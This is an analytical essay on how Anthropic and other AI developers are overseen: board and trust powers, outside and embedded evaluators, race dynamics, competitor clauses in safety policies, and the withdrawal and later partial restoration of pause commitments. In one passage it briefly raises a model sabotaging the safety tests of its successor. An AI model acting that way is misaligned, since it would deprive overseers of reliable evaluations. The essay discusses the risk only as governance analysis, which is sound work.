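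Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the company's stock-market filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither works for Anthropic, which is an advantage in supervising it, but both depend on management for most of what they know about its models. Anthropic has used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Most listed companies must fill that committee with independent members.

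### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has more power over Anthropic than any other body that is financially independent of the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reported that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively choose the other three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It can, however, replace the directors it has elected with others who would. Four directors could also vote down a weaker policy, but they would be using their own judgement, since the trust chooses directors and does not instruct them.

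In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy expanded the trust's formal role. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These powers matter because trustees are unlikely to take a step as drastic as replacing directors on suspicion alone, and they can now have someone with technical knowledge examine the evidence first.

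The founders can dissolve the trust only if all seven of them agree and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights approves. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for extra tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers. thezvi read the stock-market filing in much the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The unanimity requirement gives some protection, since a single founder who sided with the trustees could block the dissolution.

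No such dispute has become public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them hold back the Mythos model for several months in 2026, when they felt ahead of their rivals. That is evidence that the structure allows caution when everyone in charge wants it. It is unknown whether the trust could impose caution on unwilling founders, and the power to dissolve the trust would put pressure on the trustees even if nobody used it.

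### Staff who can report a breach

Employees see things that directors and trustees do not, and Anthropic lets them report concerns anonymously. They can choose who receives a report, and at least one of the options is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person who reports from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

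All of these reports go to people inside the company or on its board. If Anthropic confirms a breach with a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Fewer people can now judge a Risk Report in full. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. Now 200 employees are guaranteed it, fewer than 4 per cent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300. The company explained that some information is relevant to risk but too sensitive to circulate widely. It still gives the rest of its cleared staff a version with few redactions.

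These employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares at the time of the listing, according to NPR, an average of about $44 million each, though the holdings are certainly uneven. An employee who exposes a serious breach could therefore lose a great deal if the share price falls. But an employee who has become rich can afford to resign, and many joined the company because they cared about safety.

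Contact with outside evaluators can be risky for employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who believe Balesni and Korbak's account will be slower to tell an evaluator where to look.

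### Outside review of Risk Reports

An outside reviewer has less to lose than an employee. Anthropic requires its reviewers to have experience testing for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in the company. It also says they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The reviewer judges whether a Risk Report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. The reviewer may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

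The review's timing weakens it as a check. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. A critical review can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but the model may already be in use. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

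Redaction limited what the public could check in a separate investigation by METR in the autumn of 2026. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR said the public would therefore have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

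Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a serious argument, but outsiders can't test it without the redacted evidence. A redacted review is still better than none. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them.

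The review also let others compare Anthropic's position with its policy. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its filing of 10 November, five days after METR's report. McCandlish had already announced that the company would say where it stood against its policy, so the review may not have caused that conclusion, but it did make it harder for Anthropic to say nothing.

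### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company for an extended period. Anthropic says they will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Ordinary testers see a finished model for a few days or weeks, so they miss breaches that an embedded evaluator could notice, such as a skipped test or an ignored warning.

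Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, that they control their own findings, and that they be protected from retaliation. Accenture also looks like an odd choice by the standard of Anthropic's own rules for reviewers of Risk Reports, which exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

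The right to publish has been the most disputed term. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have changed its position towards some evaluators.

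Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fairly describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

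A company that controls access can influence what evaluators write, even without a formal veto. In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face for OpenAI. They had planned two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits, because they found gaps in the data. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The two groups praised the access they eventually received and stood by their findings. But they said their concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

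This candid admission probably describes a general pressure, since an evaluator that offends a company may not be let in again. A tax inspector doesn't risk losing access by writing a harsh report. Embedding can greatly improve what outsiders know, but it gives them little power as long as the company selects the evaluators and can send them away.

### Reputation and resignations

Critics can publicly punish a company only for what they can find out. In May 2025 a journalist compared versions of Anthropic's policy and noticed that the company had dropped the first version's commitment to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date and that its website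 described past changes. The website's main list of versions did not mention this change, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did. The episode supports keeping clear change logs, since most readers will never compare two long policies line by line.

The larger retreat of February 2026 was easy to see. thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting openly that it would not keep its earlier commitment, but argued that the company had still broken promises people had relied on, which would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Nine months later Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, so if the loss of reputation cost it any money, the amount was too small to notice. That same morning, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute,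 which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had criticised the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

Reputation seems to work better through employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Amodei responded with the essay that called for a slower pace and for embedded evaluators. One resignation contributed to a new promise within days. But a company chooses how it responds to this kind of pressure. Coxon's departure led to no ruling on whether Anthropic had broken its policy, and the essay added commitments without making the old ones any firmer.

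### Shareholders and securities law

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, giving public shareholders an interest in the company's conduct but very little control over it. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explained, so all the public shareholders together could not outvote them. This protects safety decisions from impatient investors, but it also prevents investors who care about safety from forcing the company to keep its policy.

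Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects and with its stated purpose. It warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with" its financial interests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Its legal form gives directors a good answer to a shareholder who complains about an expensive delay, but does not require them to delay.

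Securities law, unlike the other substitutes, penalizes lying, which makes a statement in a prospectus more credible than a promise on a website. About a month before the public announcement, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had postponed training its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check when training began. It still accepted that the company had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

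However, the law protects investors only against misleading statements and does not require a company to be safe. Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its filing to risks and warned that there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would be adequate. Given that warning, a failure of the safeguards would not by itself make the prospectus false. A company can reduce its legal exposure by keeping its commitments or by promising less, which lawyers often find easier.

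It is too early to say how investors react to caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day in November when it announced its training delay and a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But, as Tech Trenches noted, index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tallarita expects share prices to react badly when a safety decision hurts profits.

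### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four measures. In two of them, the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

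The accord extends the idea of outside assessment to companies that had said less about it than Anthropic and OpenAI. It also lets critics ask each of the six companies who its evaluator is. But the accord has no legal force (Trump called it "morally binding"), and Reuters found nothing in it about how the reviews should work. A company could hire a friendly firm, limit what it sees and keep the report private, and still claim to have complied. The accord also signalled that no federal regulation was coming for now. That may have done more harm than the accord did good, since the prospect of regulation is one of the main reasons an industry takes its own rules seriously.

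### The chemical industry's experience

Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to show results. In 1984 a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry's reputation collapsed. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme its members had to join. They promised to follow written codes on pollution, accidents, transport and relations with the public. For more than a decade, the programme required no outside inspection, and the association did not expel members who failed to comply.

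King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. Members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with, and improved more slowly after the programme started.

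Firms that joined the programme may have differed from those that did not, and might have polluted even more without it. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used statistical methods designed to correct for such differences, with a sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Both studies found that a code without penalties did not reduce pollution, and the code may have shielded members from criticism for doing less.

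*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found a very different result for accidents, estimating that membership reduced their likelihood by roughly two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its workers, while emissions mainly harm the neighbours. Firms appear to follow voluntary rules much better when breaking them harms the firms themselves.

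If the same holds for AI, developers should be most reliable at protecting their model weights, because theft hurts them directly, and least reliable at preventing harm that falls almost entirely on others, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon. The comparison is not exact, since a catastrophe traced to one model might also ruin its developer. But a company deciding whether to release a model weighs that small chance of ruin against nearly certain revenue.

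### Nuclear power and the conditions for peer pressure

The best-known success of self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO regularly sent teams, which included experienced staff on loan from other operators, to inspect every plant. The teams graded each plant, and INPO's president presented the grades to the chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive with a badly run plant had to face peers who knew the business and had reason to be angry.

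They had reason to, because the operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Each operator therefore depended on the worst one, and the book's title refers to this situation. Plant safety improved greatly during the 1980s, with emergency shutdowns, the usual measure, becoming much less frequent. The government also tightened its rules in those years, so nobody can say precisely how much of the improvement INPO produced.

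Peer pressure did not work alone. The industry's insurer required INPO membership for cover and took INPO's grades into account, so a bad inspection could cost a company money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, could also shut a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. The company changed only after the commission closed the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board bluntly that its management had failed, and the top executives left.

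AI developers operate under some of the same conditions as INPO's members. There are few leading companies, their engineers understand one another's work, and an accident at one harms the others. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 led to demands for rules covering the whole industry. The companies' shared interest in preventing accidents could support peer inspection. The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious body to organise it, though it has not published inspections of its members.

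AI companies mostly lack the conditions that gave INPO its force. No insurer is known to require a peer inspection as a condition of covering a leading AI developer, and at the end of 2026 no American agency had a nuclear regulator's power to halt a laboratory's work on safety grounds. INPO's example also suggests that publishing findings matters less than getting them to people who can act on them. Its grades were confidential, but executives, insurers and officials with that power saw them. An AI company's unredacted findings go to its own management, board and selected staff, and to reviewers who can only comment.

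In the 1980s most American electricity companies also had a regional monopoly, so they lost no customers by lending an engineer to inspect another company's plant. AI developers sell to the same buyers and treat much of what an inspector would need to see as a trade secret. A better-designed institution could not easily remove this difference. The safeguards that developers discussed with evaluators included a ban on working inside two laboratories at the same time.

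## Do the commitments survive competition?

A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't. If every developer tries to avoid that loss, all of them may go faster than any of them would like, which is a collective action problem. Anthropic gave this problem as the reason for withdrawing its central safety promise in February 2026.

### A game with two companies

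Suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready or race ahead. The figures below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the company making the choice, counting money and safety together.

| This company's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 in one version of the game, 2 in the other | 1 |

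When a company gets 4 from racing alone, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, both companies race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Racing alone might be worth only 2, perhaps because customers punish recklessness or because the company fears an accident with its own model. A company then prefers to hold back if its rival does, since that is worth 3, but it still prefers to race if its rival races. Its choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding back is better only when p is more than one half. Two companies that would both rather be careful may race because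 neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

In this milder game, a company can solve the problem by promising to hold back no matter what. A rival that believes the promise will hold back too, because that is then its best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believes the same promise will race, getting 4 and leaving the careful company with 0.

A company can protect itself from that result by promising to hold back only if its rival does. In the milder game, this promise is enough if each side can check what the other is doing, because neither gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating still yields 4 rather than 3, so breaking the promise must carry a penalty greater than 1. Without a regulator, the main penalty is that the other company starts racing too.

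How well that penalty works depends on how long the race lasts and how quickly rivals discover cheating. Suppose the companies choose again in every round, and d is the chance that there will be another round. A company that keeps holding back gets 3 each time, while one that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Holding back is the better choice if d is above one third. If the rival needs two rounds to discover the cheating, d must be above 0.58. Slow verification therefore makes cooperation harder. So does a belief that the next round may settle the race permanently, which companies have reason to hold if they expect AI to build its own successors soon.

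Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 partly to provide this verification. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that voluntary standards among companies would work better if permanent evaluators could verify them. He also conceded that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to delay products can look like a cartel.

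*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first, each choosing how much care to take rather than simply whether to race or hold back. Taking more care slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins. In this model, the danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with how bad each team thinks it would be for another to win.

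The danger also grows when the teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a leader that knows the second team is close behind takes less care. Evaluators who move between companies should therefore be careful about what they pass on. Reporting that a rival's safeguards are in place supports cooperation, but revealing that the rival is only a month behind may destroy it. The model assumes a single race with one winner, so it probably exaggerates the pressure on companies that have traded the lead for years.

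Nobody knows which version of the game AI companies are playing. One early episode looks like the 0 in the table. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude but held it back because Amodei feared setting off a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway, which probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But Anthropic made this decision privately, without a public promise that a rival could have matched, so the episode is weak evidence of how rivals respond to promises.

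Amodei believes that being careful often benefits a company. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, a company gains less from speed alone than it seems to. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in, and that Anthropic's success also draws its rivals into building more powerful AI. Pressure from recruits can plausibly persuade a company to publish a risk report, but it is much less likely to persuade one to give up half a year of sales.

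### What the policies let companies do when rivals are careless

Most of the leading policies make some allowance for competitors. The table compares six versions.

| Policy | What rivals must do or have done | What the company may or must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, 2023 | A clearly bad actor is scaling so recklessly that it will probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | May loosen its own restrictions |
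| Anthropic's RSP, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | May lower its required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than that developer |
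| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Other public models already offer similar abilities | May take this into account when judging whether its own release is acceptable |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Other tools already make a catastrophic scenario possible | Need not treat its model as Critical, because a Critical model must "uniquely enable" the scenario |
| Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | Rivals are far behind, or all of them have strong safeguards | Must delay its own models until their safety meets a stated standard |

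OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards and share evidence that they are still more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. OpenAI can't lower its safeguards to the level of its weakest rival's, but it can lower them to just above that level.

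Meta's threshold can loosen without an announcement, because it includes a comparison with what others have released. A model that would have counted as Critical last year may not count this year if someone else has since released something similar. The full rule therefore applies to the first company to build a dangerous ability but may not apply to those that follow. Google DeepMind's comparison has a similar weakness, though it is only one of several considerations in a judgement about release.

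Under Anthropic's current clause, in Appendix A of version 3.4, rivals' conduct is a reason for Anthropic to do more, whereas it used to be a reason to do less than it had promised. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors were careless. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds the stronger ones if it has a clear lead or if others adopt them too.

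The appendix describes three situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction before it proceeds. In the third, a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

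The two clauses that require delay will seldom apply. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

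The condition in the clause about careful competitors is not met if even one competitor is careless. If each of five rivals had an 80 per cent chance of qualifying, and the chances were independent, all five would qualify only about a third of the time. The newsletter Tech Trenches made the same complaint about a June 2026 slowdown pledge that depended on every rival joining. It called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would never join.

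Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies, and will then have to use its best judgement. The clauses are the kind of conditional promise that can work in the milder game, but they lack the verification that would make them reliable. Embedded evaluators might eventually provide it, if they could tell rivals about a company's safeguards without revealing its capabilities.

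### How measuring marginal risk can lower everyone's standards

All the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards rest on an argument about marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, a terrorist will use that one, and a second developer's safeguards prevent little harm. This reasoning is often sound for a single decision.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than a fifth. Five companies release models in turn, and each raises the risk by the full fifth from the level the last one left. Every release passes the test, yet the total risk has multiplied by about 2.5. Safeguards can decline in the same way, because each relaxation gives the next company a weaker standard to compare itself with.

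When the baseline is fixed to a particular year, a rival's careless release cannot make a new model look less dangerous. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic measured help with weapons against the online resources of 2023, expressly so that it could see how much risk the current generation of models was creating. OpenAI's threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021. But the competitor clauses in the same policies, which govern what happens once a model has crossed a threshold, let the baseline move.

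Marginal reasoning works for misuse, where one unprotected model can replace another, but it is much weaker for harm that a model might cause by itself, such as sabotaging the safety tests of its successor. A badly controlled model at one company does not make one at another company any safer, and the two risks add up. A company is therefore wrong to use its rivals' carelessness to excuse poor control of its own models, even if the same argument would be fair for letting a model answer a chemistry question.

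The strongest argument for competitor clauses is that fixed rules favour the least careful developers. Anthropic argues in version 3.4 that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is strong against a long halt in training by one company, but weaker against safeguards that slow a company only slightly. Anthropic, for example, met the ASL-3 standard by itself, at what it called reasonable cost.

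Version 3.4 tries to limit the abuse of marginal reasoning by requiring disclosure. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, its Risk Report must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. The report must also state the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This improves on Meta's undisclosed comparison because outsiders can see the argument, but it does not stop the total risk from rising.

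### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a rule for pausing if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and the company could not put them in place at once. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network. If those measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not secure them.

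Under the rule, Anthropic would also monitor each new model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and compare its abilities with those of the model that needed the stronger security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic promised to "pause training" until it had met the security standard and shown that the standard was sufficient. The company expected to need its stronger restrictions rarely, but it published the conditions for starting and ending a pause.

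Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had defended this design in *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (2023), when campaigners were asking for an immediate halt to training powerful models. Hubinger argued that a pause is workable when it has clear conditions for stopping and resuming training, and that responsible scaling policies could provide both. Companies could agree to such a pause in advance because they had not yet met the conditions, and governments could later turn the same conditions into law. His argument depends on companies keeping the condition for stopping in their policies until a model meets it.

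Version 3.0 removed the general promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the new policy left unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out the measures it still promised to take alone. The ASL-3 protections stayed, but stronger security, at RAND's level SL4, now appeared only among the recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the old policy's ASL-4 standard. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make a reasoned case, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

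Anthropic presented the change as a response to three developments. First, tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, politics in Washington had turned against regulation. Third, the higher levels of the policy required protections that one company might be unable to build on its own.

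Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that its biggest change was dropping the implied promise to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund report that he stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

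Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could oblige it to take very expensive measures or even to pause. Removing the obligation should make the company more honest about what its models can do, and there is some evidence that it did. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. This was easier to declare because less depended on it than before. Under version 2.2, a finding that AI progress was accelerating dramatically would have called for at least ASL-4 security, so the company would have had a strong reason to wait.

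Anthropic's evidence does not show that the next security standard it had promised was impossible to meet. It cited a finding by RAND that SL5, a standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible". In version 2.2, however, Anthropic had promised at least SL4, one level lower, for its most advanced research threshold, though it expected that it might need more. Meeting SL4 would have been expensive and perhaps slow. Anthropic could have kept that promise and made only the higher level depend on its rivals.

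### Did Anthropic break its word?

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and actually paused when necessary, but by its own account it would then have lost the ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to call its added risk small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow.

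Their preference rests partly on their view that Anthropic was already unlikely to keep its old promise to pause. Losing that promise would matter much more to anyone who had thought a pause likely. They also accept that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved others to act, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and still defends a release will attract far less attention.

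The temptation they saw in the second option also remains after the rewrite. Version 3.4 still allows Anthropic to justify going ahead by comparing its risk with that of other developers. The argument has moved from a footnote to a published report, so more people can object to it, but the company still gains as much as before by finding that its contribution is small.

thezvi's charge, that Anthropic broke promises on which other people had relied, is harder to answer. The company's defenders reply that the policy was always conditional and always open to revision. The footnote in version 2.2 did say that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. But that footnote required a rival to have done so, or to be about to. Anthropic did not invoke it. Version 3.4 describes the situation it fears, in which one developer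 pauses for safety while others go ahead without strong protections, and adds that it "has not yet arisen". Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy and removed the promise before the footnote's condition had to be tested.

Readers also had good reason to take the promise seriously. After spending three days at Anthropic's offices in 2024, including a long interview with Amodei, TIME reported that the company had pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safety measures. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. So the company probably broke none of its own rules, but it let people rely on a promise that it considered less firm than they did.

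Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise matters even to people who never expected a pause. In the milder version of the two-company game, each company holds back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Anthropic's promise could raise a rival's estimate of that likelihood, but withdrawing it before it became burdensome gave rivals a reason to put less trust in its next one. Williams and Freund were more worried that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

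Anthropic could have limited this damage without giving up much. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. A rival's behaviour would not excuse breaking either commitment. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, then by its own logic it should have been pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for a law, published in November 2026, partly met that criticism.

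### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the decision did not follow a security incident and was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

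The company described the work behind the delay. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it had set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and begun to review its training data, while smaller research projects continued. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, added that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Losing those people may slow the company more than the six-week delay.

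Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It kept selling the models it had already released, including Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Scripps News reported that Amodei described the delays to both internal and commercial model launches as costly.

The waiting period is a separate measure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to build the next one. Amodei called the rule an experiment and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

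Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If two frontier models finished training 48 days apart, a 14-day wait would still leave the older one available for capability research for 34 days before the newer one was finished. With a 60-day wait, the newer model would be finished before the older one could be used for that research. Release dates are an imperfect guide to training dates, but Anthropic's version would clearly slow capability research only mildly.

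Outsiders cannot check either measure. Tech Trenches objects that nobody has promised to log which projects use a new model during the 14 days, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. The second objection is more serious, because much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. The exemption could therefore cover a lot of ordinary development even if everyone acts in good faith.

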